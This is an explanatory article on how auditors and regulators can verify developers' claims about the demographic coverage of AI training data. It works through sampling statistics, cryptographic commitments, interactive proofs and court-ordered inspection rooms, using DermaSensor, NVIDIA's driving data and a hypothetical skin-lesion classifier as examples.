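# How outsiders can verify what AI developers say about the coverage of their training data

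## What does a claim about training data coverage say, and what would verify it?

To train a machine-learning model, a developer collects records (photographs, recordings, texts, sensor readings) and runs a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit those records. Models tend to do badly on people and situations that are missing or rare in the records, and some laws now require representative data for high-risk systems. Developers therefore often claim that their training data match the population, include every group, or span the conditions in which the system will work.

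Outsiders mostly take claims about training data coverage on trust. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024, since updated) gives two examples: OpenAI's statement that it filtered personal information out of the data for GPT-5, and the claim that the open model Apertus was trained on under-represented languages. Neither came with a proof, so people believe them as far as they trust the organisation. The developer makes the claim, and the auditor is anyone who checks it, including a regulator. Research papers often call them the prover and the verifier.

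### Which data, and why outsiders rarely see them

Developers usually split their records into three sets. They use training data to set the model's parameters. They use validation data, which some call tuning data, to choose between versions of the model and to set cut-offs, such as how suspicious a mole must look before the system flags it. They hold back test data until the end to measure how well the finished model performs.

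A claim about "our data" could refer to any of these, and the difference can be large. DermaSensor is a handheld device that shines light on a skin lesion to help a non-specialist doctor decide whether to refer the patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in January 2024. The agency's decision summary, which Innolitics' *DEN230008* (2024) reproduces, groups the patients by Fitzpatrick type, a six-step scale from very pale skin (I) to very dark (VI). Types V and VI account for 11 of the 1,067 entries in the training data, about 1%, and 70 of the 438 in the tuning data, or 16%. A claim of "at least 15% dark skin" would have been true of the tuning data, but nobody could have shown it for the training data, because 367 training entries have no recorded skin type. The true share there could in principle be anywhere from 1% to 35%. Records can also move from one set to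 another. In an earlier study the developers trained on 950 lesions and tested on 361 others, and they later used the whole set for training.

Developers have reasons not to disclose all their training data. Medical images fall under privacy rules, and a large, well-labelled dataset is a business asset. Duddu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, judge that showing the data to an auditor may not be legally or commercially viable. Regulators accept part of this argument. The FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) keeps trade secrets out of the public evidence, but requires manufacturers to describe on the label the patients whose data was used for training. Copyright is a third reason, because a list of every book and picture a developer copied would give rights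 holders evidence of the copying.

Outsiders may be unable to check a dataset's coverage even when it is openly published. In October 2025 NVIDIA released 1,727 hours of driving recordings for work on autonomous vehicles. The licence treats benchmarking results as confidential and forbids users to infer or label the race, ethnicity, gender, age or health of anyone in the recordings. The ban on inferring these traits is a sensible privacy rule, but it also means that someone who has downloaded every clip is not allowed to count how many of the pedestrians are old or dark-skinned.

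### What "representative" can mean

Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017) describes the data behind the iPhone's face recognition as over a billion images from participants around the world, who formed "a representative group of people accounting for gender, age, ethnicity, and other factors". Apple did not give the share or number of participants in each group, or name a population to compare them with. Even an auditor with full access to the images could not show this claim to be false, because it does not rule out any specific mix of participants.

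In 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller identified six uses of the term "representative sample". *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) describes them: unsupported praise for the data, a miniature of the population, a sample free of selective forces, a typical or ideal case, coverage of the population's variety, and a placeholder for a sampling method explained later. Apple's sentence is close to unsupported praise. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also read 108 papers that introduced datasets at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021. Coverage appeared in 61% of them, the miniature in 14% and unsupported praise in 9% (a paper could use several meanings).

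Nobody can inspect a sample and confirm that it resembles the population in every respect. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace statisticians' solution to Jerzy Neyman, who in 1934 applied the word "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample. A statistician can say that a given method yields accurate estimates on average, with a known margin of error. This rarely helps with AI, because developers seldom use probability sampling to gather training data. They scrape the data, buy it or reuse data collected for another purpose. The remaining option is to compare the data with the population on specific attributes, which is possible only if the developer's claim names them.

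Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reduce most of the meanings to two that an auditor can measure. Reflection means that the data mimic the population's distribution, and coverage means that they include its variety, whatever the proportions. With a fixed number of records, the two conflict, because each extra record from a small group displaces one from a large group. The researchers took census records of 156,532 working Californians and drew samples a fifth of that size to train a model that predicts income. A sample matched to the full data on age, sex and race did almost exactly as well as the full data (mean squared error 0.7915 against 0.7912). A coverage sample, which favoured people from sparsely populated regions of the data, did worse overall, at 0.8321, but cut a measure of the disparity in predictions between White and Native American people from 0.240 to 0.164. A second coverage method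 lost less accuracy but reduced the disparity less.

### Shares, counts and conditions

Checkable claims come in three kinds. One is that each group's share of the data matches its share of a stated reference population, which is representativeness in the strict sense. The DermaSensor summary contains roughly this kind of claim, with people who get skin cancer as the reference population. In it, the FDA attributes the large share of older, light-skinned patients to the higher rate of skin cancer among them.

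A single number can express how far the shares depart from the reference. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) uses total variation distance. If group *g* has share $p_g$ in the reference population and $q_g$ in the data, the distance is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g |p_g - q_g|,$$

which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two have no group in common. Scores like this are forgiving of small groups. Leave out entirely a group that makes up 1% of the population, spread its share over the others, and the distance is 0.01, a near-perfect result.

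Data can also score well on a measure from aviation while missing a condition entirely. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) compares data with a target distribution using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$, where *P* is the target and *Q* the data. An empty category would make this infinite, so the paper sets a minimum value of one in a million for *Q*. With that floor, a condition that should make up 1% of the data but never occurs gives a divergence of about 0.08, which is "good" on the paper's scale. This example shows why the paper's method also needs its separate check for missing combinations, which comes after the divergence.

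The remedy for small groups is a claim of the second kind, a minimum count for every group. The formal definition comes from database research, from Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*. Take a dataset *D* whose records carry several attributes, each with a limited list of values. A pattern *P* fixes the values of some attributes and leaves the rest open: "type VI skin, any age, sole of the foot". The coverage of the pattern is the number of records that match it,

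$$cov(P, D) = |\{t \in D : t \text{ matches } P\}|,$$

and the dataset covers *P* if this number reaches a threshold τ. If a pattern falls short, every narrower pattern inside it falls short too, so it is enough to report the broadest failures. Asudeh and colleagues call these maximal uncovered patterns: each lies below the threshold, although it would reach it if any one of its fixed attributes were left open. *Representation Bias in Data* (2022), a survey of the field, likewise defines groups by combinations of attribute values.

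A dataset can cover every value of each attribute and still lack enough records for some combinations of them. Asudeh and colleagues examined records of 6,889 people from a US criminal justice dataset by sex, age group, race and marital status, with the coverage threshold τ set at 10. Each individual value met the threshold, but there were 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which combined just two attributes. For example, the dataset included only two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended more than once. Some uncovered patterns are harmless because the combination hardly exists in real life. An expert has to exclude these by hand, which gives a developer some room to exclude inconvenient ones too.

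The usual rule of thumb for the threshold τ is about 30 records per group, and one survey handbook suggests 20 to 50. These figures come from the statistics of estimating averages and may not be enough for an image classifier with millions of parameters, so a developer who claims coverage should state τ and justify the choice.

NVIDIA lists the number of 20-second clips in its driving data from each of 25 countries. The smallest figure is Bulgaria's 954, a little over five hours, so the claim "at least 900 clips from every country" is true. NVIDIA does not claim that the shares match national populations, and that claim would be false, since Estonia supplies 4,186 clips and Romania 2,807, though Romania has more than ten times as many people. DermaSensor's training data would fall short on minimum counts even if their shares followed the incidence of skin cancer, because they include only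 three entries of skin type VI, far below any threshold in use.

In the third kind of claim, a developer states that its data span a set of conditions. NVIDIA lists four levels of traffic, four types of road, four kinds of weather, three road surfaces, and day and night. These make 384 combinations, but the company publishes no count for any combination or any single condition, and one foggy clip would be enough to make the claim about fog true. That would not be enough under European aviation rules, so Stefani and colleagues separate completeness (whether the data span the combinations of operating conditions) from representativeness (whether the data follow the prescribed distribution). For the data that auditors themselves use, *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses "coverage" to mean only that a case or condition is present, and "sufficiency" to mean that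 there is enough of it. A reader who sees the word "coverage" in a developer's document should find out which of these the developer meant.

### An invented example

Suppose a company trains a skin-lesion classifier on 400,000 images and tells its customers that at least 15% of the images show dark skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI). This example is invented so that we can compare the methods of verification on a single case.

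The claim is precise by the standards of the field. It sets a minimum for one share, and because the total is known, it also implies at least 60,000 images. But it doesn't specify a reference population. It also combines two skin types, so 59,990 images of type V and ten of type VI would satisfy it. It counts images, and one patient can supply dozens (the 950 lesions in DermaSensor's earlier training set yielded some 4,200 light readings). Nor does it mention diagnosis, so all 60,000 images could show harmless moles, leaving the model with no training examples of melanoma on dark skin. The formal definition of coverage does not detect this gap by default, because Asudeh and colleagues leave out the attribute that the model has to predict. An auditor of a medical classifier would want to include it.

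### Five links from the records to the model in use

Take the claim as it stands. To verify it fully, an auditor needs evidence for five separate things.

1. **The records are real and correctly labelled.** The 60,000 images must come from actual patients with dark skin, and not from software that darkened pictures of pale skin. Labels are the harder half. HAM10000, a widely used public set of skin-lesion images, records no skin type, and Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Representativity*, point out that a close-up of a lesion is a poor guide to it, since lesions on dark-skinned people often sit on the paler palms and soles. Automatic labelling does not rescue the count. Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2023), in *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets*, found ready-made predictors of a person's group too unreliable to detect gaps by themselves,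 and turned to human crowd workers.

2. **The count is right.** Given the labels, this is arithmetic. It becomes difficult only when the auditor may not see the records.

3. **The dataset checked is the complete one.** Suppose that only 20,000 of the 400,000 images, or 5%, show dark skin. A developer that shows the auditor 130,000 images, with all the dark-skinned ones among them, passes at 15.4%.

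4. **The model was trained on that dataset.** The same developer could buy 50,000 images of dark skin, put them in the folder and never train on them. The folder would then hold 70,000 such images out of 450,000, or 15.6%, and the count would be correct. Duddu and colleagues build their cryptographic check around this gap: it must establish that the data have the stated share and also that the model came from those same data. Publication does not close the gap. As Guo and colleagues note, repeating the training is very costly for a large model, and chance variation in the process means that an honest repetition may not reproduce the model exactly.

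5. **The model in use is that model.** Developers update and replace their systems. A hospital that sends images to a remote service sees only the answers, and cannot tell from them which version produced them.

Each link needs its own evidence. For example, a dermatologist who relabels every image by hand can settle whether the first link holds, but this tells her nothing about the fourth.

Attempts to join the links often use two tools. One is a commitment, a short code that the developer computes from the whole dataset and hands over in advance. If anyone later changes, adds or removes a single image, the code no longer matches. This holds the developer to one dataset without showing it to the auditor, so the developer cannot substitute a better one after hearing what the audit will look for. A commitment is not evidence that the images are genuine, because 400,000 forged images would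 also produce a valid code.

An attestation is a signed statement that some fact holds. A hospital can attest that it supplied 12,000 images, a dermatologist that she assigned the skin types, and certain processors that they ran a particular program. Its worth depends on who or what signed, what the signer was in a position to know, and how hard the signature is to forge. (Duddu and colleagues use the word more widely, for any technical procedure by which a developer demonstrates a property of a model.)

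An audit can accept a false claim, for example when the true share of dark skin is 9%, or reject a true one. The first error, a false acceptance, mostly harms patients, and the second, a false rejection, mostly harms the developer. Making a given test less prone to one error usually makes it more prone to the other, so Duddu and colleagues hold one of the two rates at 5% and let the other vary. With a false acceptance rate of 5%, one false claim in twenty gets through, but the share of accepted claims that are false also depends on how many developers make false claims to begin with. If both error rates are 5% and 20 out of 100 claims are false, the audit accepts 77 claims, one of which is false. If 80 are false, it accepts 23, four of which are false.

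### Was the reference population well chosen?

Even if all five links hold, 15% can be the wrong figure. The right figure depends on whom the data should represent. For the invented classifier, that could be the residents of the country where the company sells it, the people who consult a doctor about a mole, or the people who turn out to have melanoma. These groups differ a good deal, and matching the last one would justify including very few images of dark skin.

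HAM10000 shows how easy it is to misjudge which population a dataset should be compared with. It has roughly 20 images of lighter skin for every one of darker skin. Morales-Forero and colleagues compare this ratio with melanoma rates of 22 per 100,000 among lighter-skinned people and 0.9 per 100,000 among darker-skinned people, and acknowledge that the dataset may reflect its source population, although classifiers trained on it still did worse on darker skin. But those rates are per head, so they imply about 24 cases to one only where the two groups are equally large. The images came from Austria and Australia, where the groups differ in size, so the match is looser than it looks. Noticing this requires asking which population the figures describe.

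Sometimes the reference figures do not exist. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. Stefani and colleagues propose taking the target distribution from real-world data if possible, then from reference simulations, then from an assumption with a physical rationale, and finally from expert judgement or existing standards. If none of these is available, the engineer flags the parameter as undefined. Otherwise, the engineer records where the target came from and why it was chosen. The checklist in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) has developers define the target population and report how far the data deviate from it. It also warns against claiming global representativeness unless the composition of the data follows known geographic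 and epidemiological variation.

The auditor has to make this judgement, because no cryptographic proof or signature can settle it. But the auditor can require the developer to name the reference population, and the source of the population figures, before anyone counts the images. A developer that can choose after the count has a good chance of finding some population that its data happen to match.

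## What can an auditor learn from a random sample of the records?

A dermatologist who spends half a minute on each image would need about 3,300 hours to assign a skin type to all of the hypothetical classifier's 400,000 training images, but only a little over eight hours for a sample of 1,000. A sample also exposes fewer patients' images and less of the developer's property. The developer claimed that at least 15% of the images show dark skin. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 images at random, each with the same chance of selection, and the dermatologist finds dark skin in 120 of them, or 12%.

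### From the sample to the whole dataset

The estimate is 12%, but another 1,000 images would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error measures this variation. For a share $\hat p$ in a sample of $n$ records from a dataset of $M$, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}\;\sqrt{\frac{M-n}{M-1}},$$

which comes to 1.03 percentage points here. In about 95% of samples the estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 14%. The claimed 15% lies outside it. If the true share were 15%, a random sample would contain 120 or fewer dark-skin images only about 0.4% of the time, so the auditor can reject the claim.

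The size of the dataset affects the precision only through the second square root, which is 0.95 for a dataset of 10,000 images, 0.999 for 400,000 and practically 1 for four billion. Precision therefore depends almost entirely on the number of images drawn, and an auditor of four billion images needs no larger sample than an auditor of 400,000. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many images.

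When the result is closer to 15%, the auditor has to choose which error to limit. To fail at most 5% of developers whose true share is exactly 15%, the auditor would reject the claim at 131 dark-skin images or fewer. A dataset with a true share of 12% would then pass in 13% of audits, and one with 14% would pass in 78%. The auditor could instead put the burden of proof on the developer and accept the claim only at 170 images or more. This limits false acceptances to 5%, but a developer with a true share of 17% would fail about half the time. Reducing both errors requires a larger sample.

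The formula assumes that the auditor draws each image independently. Drawing 50 patients and taking all 20 images of each would be easier, but all of a patient's images show the same skin type. Those 1,000 images therefore provide about as much information about skin type as 50 independent ones, and the interval around 12% widens to roughly 3% to 21%.

An auditor who knows something about the list beforehand can gain precision by stratified sampling: divide the records into groups (strata), sample each one separately, and weight the results by the size of each stratum,

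$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h,$$

where $W_h$ is the stratum's share of the dataset. Say that 300,000 of the images come from Swedish clinics, where 2% show dark skin, and 100,000 from Brazilian clinics, where 42% do. The overall share is again 12%. With 750 Swedish and 250 Brazilian images, the margin of error falls from 2.0 points to 1.7. With 460 and 540 it falls to 1.4, because the Brazilian images vary more and repay closer study. If the developer filed some images under the wrong country, the estimate is still right on average, provided that the auditor samples every stratum and weights it by the number of records filed there.

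### Rare errors and rare groups

An auditor who finds no errors in 59 randomly chosen records can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. If 5% of the records were wrong, the chance of drawing 59 correct ones in a row would be $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 records without an error. In general, $n$ error-free records give an upper limit of about $3/n$.

By the same arithmetic, small groups are hard to find. If a group makes up 0.1% of the data, the auditor needs about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one member, since $0.999^{2995}$ is just under 0.05. One member is far too few to judge coverage. The usual threshold is 30, and the auditor would have to draw 30,000 records to expect that many.

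Finding a fixed number of bad records is harder still, and here the size of the dataset does matter. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, give the probability that a sample of $n$ records out of $M$ includes at least one of $k$ bad ones:

$$P = 1 - \binom{M-k}{n}\Big/\binom{M}{n}.$$

A random sample works well for estimating what share of the records is of a given kind, but it can easily miss a handful of forgeries. An auditor who opens a random tenth of the records has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one forgery if there are fifty, but only a 10% chance if there is just one. If ten images in a set of 400,000 are forged, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all ten in about 97 audits out of 100.

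Checking a claim of a minimum count takes the auditor less work, because the developer can do the searching. The developer marks every image it counts as dark-skinned, and the auditor checks a random sample of the marked images. If the developer marks 62,000 images and all 299 in the sample are correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 99% of the marks are right. That means at least 61,380 dark-skinned images, or 15.3% of the dataset. The auditor can ignore the unmarked images, since any dark skin among them would only raise the total. This method does not work for a claim that the data match a reference population, because too many images of a group would also make that claim false.

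### Wrong labels and missing ones

So far the dermatologist has made no mistakes. Software that labels images is cheaper and makes more of them. Its sensitivity, *Se*, is the proportion of dark-skin images that it recognises as such, and its specificity, *Sp*, is the proportion of other images that it correctly leaves out. If the true share is $p$, the software reports

$$q = Se\cdot p + (1-Sp)(1-p).$$

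If the labelling software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, a group that makes up 1% of the images will appear to make up about 2.9%, with 0.9% from correct hits and 1.98% from false alarms. More than two-thirds of the flagged images are then mistakes. For larger groups, missed images and false alarms can offset each other, so a true share of 15% appears as 15.2%. Labelling errors therefore matter most for claims about small groups, and at these error rates they make the developer's coverage look better than it is.

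An auditor who knows both error rates can solve the equation for $p$. Epidemiologists, who use the result to correct disease surveys, call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

$$\hat p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

If the software, rather than the dermatologist, had flagged 120 of the 1,000 images, the corrected estimate would be 11.4%. Dividing by 0.88 also widens the margin of error from 2.0 to 2.3 percentage points. A labeller whose two rates add up to 100% provides no information.

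The corrected share is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. Suppose the auditor estimated specificity from 500 images of pale skin, of which the software mislabelled ten. The estimate is 98%, but the result is compatible with anything from 96.4% to 98.9%. With a reported share of 2.9%, those limits give a corrected share anywhere from below zero to 2%, so the auditor cannot tell whether the group is in the dataset at all. The error rates must also hold for the developer's own images, and rates that a vendor measured on well-lit studio portraits may not hold for close-ups of moles. A sounder plan is to run the software on the whole dataset, treat "flagged" and "not flagged" as two strata, and have a dermatologist label a random sample from each.

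Missing labels are a bigger problem than wrong ones because they leave a wide range of possible values for each skin type's share of the records, as in DermaSensor's training data. Sampling more records would not narrow that range. Clinics that don't record skin type may well differ from those that do, so it would be risky for the auditor to assume that the unlabeled records resemble the rest.

A dermatologist can try to judge skin type from a close-up of a lesion, but no one can tell a patient's ethnicity from one. An auditor might guess ethnicity from surnames or postcodes, but cannot work out the error rates of those guesses without some records in which ethnicity is known. The remaining options are to ask the patients or compare a sample with hospital records. If nobody did either before the developer made its claim, the developer had no count to base it on.

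### Drawing from a list the developer cannot change

If the developer chooses the 1,000 images, it can choose favorable ones. The auditor therefore needs to draw them at random from a list that the developer committed to before anyone knew which images would be drawn.

The usual tool is a hash tree. A hash function turns any file into a short code, typically 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. The developer computes a code for each record, joins the codes in pairs, computes a code for each pair, and continues until one code remains. This code, the root, is the commitment it gives the auditor. To prove later that an image was among the committed records, the developer supplies the image and the neighbouring codes on the path up to the root. For 400,000 images, the proof needs 19 codes, or about 600 bytes. The auditor recomputes the path and compares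 the result with the root, without seeing any other image. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a hash tree in which each record's code also covers its label, source and licence, so the commitment fixes the labels too.

It also matters who draws the sample. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends public random numbers for audits because the auditor then cannot bias the selection, or be accused of doing so, and the audited party cannot know it in advance. Karamuk and colleagues build a full procedure, NoCherry, on this idea. A network of organisations jointly publishes a new random number every three seconds. The developer signs a list that contains a code for each record and names one of these rounds, then sends it to several independent servers, which note when it arrives and refuse it if it is too late. The number published two rounds after the named one determines the sample,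 and anyone can recompute the selection afterwards. The draw is fair as long as any colluding members of the network are too few to predict its numbers and at least one of the servers that the auditor relies on is honest. *OVIG* (2026) also requires a commitment before the random draw, which it uses to spot-check the steps of a training run.

A dishonest developer could still commit to many versions of the same list, see which sample each one yields, and show the auditor only the best. In an example from Karamuk and colleagues, a developer has 1,000 records, ten of them bad, and the auditor opens 100. The developer escapes detection 35% of the time with one attempt and 88% with five. The skin-lesion developer with a true share of 12% passes 13% of honest audits, but with 20 secret attempts it would get a passing sample 94% of the time. NoCherry prevents this by having both sides agree on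 a name for the audit beforehand. Each server accepts only one list under that name, and the auditor asks the servers directly which list they hold, so the developer cannot discard an unfavorable sample and try again.

The auditor also needs a rule for records the developer refuses to open. A developer whose sample contains 120 dark-skin images out of 1,000 could decline to open 200 of the others, citing privacy. If the auditor leaves those out, the share rises from 12% to 15% (120 out of 800). Karamuk and colleagues advise counting every unopened record as a failure.

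The process requires little computing, and a laptop can commit to 100,000 records in a fifth of a second. The current version of NoCherry has not been used in production, and its inventors tested the timing rules with three servers on a local network.

A fair draw cannot correct a misleading list. The developer with only 20,000 dark-skin images among its 400,000 could add about 47,000 copies of them, and the list would then show 15%. Exact copies would normally produce identical codes, but NoCherry mixes a secret random value into each code to stop outsiders from testing whether a particular image is on the list, and this also hides the copies. The auditor therefore has to notice them among the opened images. A sample of 1,000 contains two copies of the same image only about a third of the time, while a sample of 3,000 does so about 97% of the time, and slight cropping would defeat a simple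 comparison. The draw also doesn't reveal whether the developer padded the list with unused images or left out pale-skin ones. Evidence that the list is complete has to come from elsewhere, such as the clinics' own counts of what they delivered.

### Claims about thousands of categories

The 15% claim divides the images into two categories, so an ordinary sample is enough to check it. A claim that covers many categories at once needs a larger sample. For example, six skin types, ten age bands, two sexes, 20 body sites and 50 diagnoses make 120,000 combinations. To estimate how many of *N* possible combinations occur in the data, an auditor working alone needs on the order of $N/\log N$ draws, or very roughly 10,000 here.

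*Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2018) began the study of how an untrusted developer could reduce the auditor's work. In an interactive proof, the developer, who knows the whole distribution, answers the auditor's questions, and the auditor checks the answers against a small random sample. An honest developer's true claim should pass with high probability, and a claim that is far from the truth should fail with high probability whatever the developer does.

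In one simple protocol, the developer sends a single message, a table with the share of every category. The auditor calculates from the table whether the claim holds, then tests whether its own sample is consistent with those shares. For N categories, the test takes about $\sqrt N/\varepsilon^2$ draws, where ε is the smallest error in the table, measured by total variation distance, that the auditor wants to detect.

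The square root comes from repeats, as with the copied images. Suppose one dataset is spread evenly over all *N* categories and another is spread evenly over a random half of them. The auditor's draws look the same in both cases until some category turns up twice, which becomes likely only after about $\sqrt N$ draws. The developer cannot help the auditor get below that limit. If it could, the auditor could write the developer's answers itself, because an honest developer's answers about a perfectly even spread are predictable. The auditor would then have a test that works without the developer and uses fewer draws than any such test can. For some other properties, Chiesa and Gur found far larger reductions in the number of draws when the auditor and developer exchange messages and the auditor keeps its random choices secret.

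*Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) shows how an auditor can check the number of categories that occur, how evenly the data are spread, and similar quantities with about $\sqrt N$ draws and without a complete table. Its protocol requires an impractical amount of computing time from the developer. *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2023) cuts that time to little more than proportional to *N*.

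1. The auditor draws on the order of $\sqrt N$ records and notes their categories. It mixes in about as many categories picked evenly from the full list of *N*, and sends the shuffled mixture to the developer.
2. For each category in the mixture, the developer states roughly how frequent it is in the data, or that it never occurs.
3. The auditor rejects if the developer has declared a category absent that came from the data. It then checks the answers for consistency. If categories with a stated frequency of $3/N$ make up 30% of the data, there must be about $N/10$ of them, so about 10% of the evenly picked categories should have received that answer.
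4. The auditor draws fresh records and counts how often the earlier categories come up again. Those with a stated frequency of $3/N$ should return at that rate.

A developer that lies cannot satisfy both checks. Suppose that it states the frequency $t$ for categories whose true frequencies $f$ vary. It cannot treat the real draws differently from the added ones, because it does not know which are which. Step 4 then requires the average of $f$ over the real draws to equal $t$, and step 3 requires the average of $1/f$ to equal $1/t$. But the average of $1/f$ is always larger than 1 divided by the average of $f$, unless $f$ is constant. Only true answers pass, apart from small deviations that the protocol tolerates. (The auditor measures very common categories directly.)

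This protocol applies only to properties that would stay the same if someone swapped the names of the categories. It can confirm that 90,000 of the 120,000 combinations occur, but not which ones. A dataset with the labels for dark and pale skin exchanged would get the same result, so the protocol cannot verify most claims about named groups.

*How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (Herman and Rothblum, 2024) removes the restriction with a hash tree. Each leaf holds the share of one category, each node above holds the sum of the two below it, and the root must equal 1. The developer sends the root and then opens the leaves that the auditor asks about, so it cannot change its answers in response to the questions. One opening also gives the total of all leaves to the left. If the developer lists the dark skin types first, the auditor can read their combined share from a single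 path. The guarantee now requires a secure hash function, and the number of draws is still about $\sqrt N/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

All these protocols require an honest random sample from the same distribution. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, call this unrealistic in many settings, because a data owner would have to disclose large parts of its data to one customer after another. They show that a different task needs only a constant number of draws, whatever the value of *N*. The auditor secretly flips a coin to choose between the dataset and a reference source, sends the developer a record from the chosen one, and asks which it came from. If the total variation distance between the two is 0.5, the developer can answer correctly 75% of the time, and if it is 0.1, no strategy is right more than 55% of the time. The auditor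 can tell these two cases apart in about 60 rounds.

The game can prove only that two sources differ, because a developer cannot fake the ability to tell them apart. It cannot show an auditor of coverage that the data match a reference population, because a developer could easily hide a difference by guessing. The game could still help a buyer who wants to confirm that a second dataset adds something to the first.

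Biswas, Bun and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles*, get below $\sqrt N$ by giving the auditor a stronger kind of access. The auditor can name two categories and receive a random record from the two combined, and repeated queries show how common one category is relative to the other. With the developer's help, the number of queries needed grows only as a power of $\log N$. The developer cannot be the one answering these queries, because the answers must be honest, but a secure enclave holding the data might be able to.

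The auditor's own sample can be sensitive too, for instance if it comes from a hospital's patients, and in the 2023 protocol the auditor sends it to the developer. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026) requires differential privacy, which means that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any exchange of messages. Under a strict version of this requirement, secret random choices no longer help the auditor in a protocol with one question and one answer. The best known method without them needs about $N^{2/3}$ draws for $N$ categories. For 120,000 categories that is 2,400 draws instead of 350, ignoring constant factors, though nobody has proved that the extra draws are necessary. The paper also gives a private one-message protocol for checking whether attributes are independent, which would suit a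 claim that images of dark and pale skin show the same mix of diagnoses. Du and colleagues withdrew other results from an earlier version because of an error.

This research is still theory, and its formulas leave out constants that could be large. Even ignoring those constants, detecting an error of 0.1 in a table of 120,000 categories takes about 35,000 draws, nearly a tenth of the invented dataset. The later protocols improve on Chiesa and Gur's simplest one mainly by not requiring the developer to send the whole table, but a table of 120,000 numbers is a small file. An auditor today would do better to ask for the table, unless the developer insists on keeping it secret. Merging categories would also reduce the number of draws. With six skin types and ten age bands, there are 60 categories, and the same formula gives about 775 draws, which a dermatologist could label in a day.

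## Can an auditor run checks on data it never sees?

Sampling exposes fewer records than opening the whole dataset, but an outsider still sees patients' photographs or text that the developer treats as a trade secret. To reduce the exposure further, the auditor can examine the data on a locked-down machine at the developer's premises and take no copies away. It can also send in a program and receive only the results, or use a secure enclave, which runs the program where nobody can observe it and signs the result. An auditor that sees less of the data has to place more trust in another person or machine.

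### Inspection rooms

In a US civil suit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Authors and newspapers who accuse AI developers of copying their work have used discovery to search training data for it. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) reported that OpenAI agreed on terms with a group of authors in September 2024. The authors' lawyers and experts would inspect the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer with no network connection. They had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a visitor's log, and could take notes but not copy training data into them. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reported that a federal magistrate judge in California adopted these terms. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025), from a suit against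 Anthropic, also provides for secured computers.

The suit that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 produced detailed terms for inspecting training data. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) covers Microsoft's post-training data, which developers use to refine a model after its main training. The inspectors give five days' notice and work in a secure room from 8:30 to 5:00 on business days, though their searches can run overnight by arrangement. They can ask Microsoft to install their own software, normally a week ahead. They may not bring in phones, cameras or drives, and Microsoft's staff may watch from outside the room to make sure nobody copies the data. To take away an excerpt for use in court, the inspectors save it in a special folder, and Microsoft has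 seven business days to hand it over or object.

The same terms let the inspectors write down statistical information, such as the number of hits a search produced, which is what an audit of coverage needs. The dermatologist who takes a little over eight hours to label 1,000 images could just about finish in one day in such a room and leave with the share that show dark skin in her notes. She could not publish that figure, because the court order lets only the other side's lawyers and approved experts see notes about the data. A regulator that wanted to announce its findings would have to negotiate different terms.

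Inspecting OpenAI's data for the Times case was slow. In a joint letter to the court on 1 November 2024, OpenAI and the newspapers and other publishers suing it gave conflicting accounts of the first three weeks. The publishers had spent 27 person-days on the inspection. They complained that it was disrupted nearly a dozen times in the first week, and that OpenAI had refused to install some software and shut down some of their searches. OpenAI replied that it had organised hundreds of terabytes of text for them, set up a powerful computer and installed hundreds of tools, and that the publishers' experts had overloaded the file system with badly formed searches.

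Later that month, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines, according to the News Plaintiffs' (2026) motion for sanctions. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI blames a change of set-up that the Times had requested and says the Times only needed to run its searches again. Much of this trouble came from the volume of text. The hypothetical set of 400,000 images, by contrast, would fit on a few disks, and an auditor could search it with ordinary tools.

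By November 2024, the publishers had reported that their searches found millions of their works in the data. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that, as of September 2026, the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and, according to OpenAI, the publishers' experts contend that 6.3 million of these were used in training. The Times and the Daily News group count a match only if 80% of an article's three-word sequences appear in the copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words.

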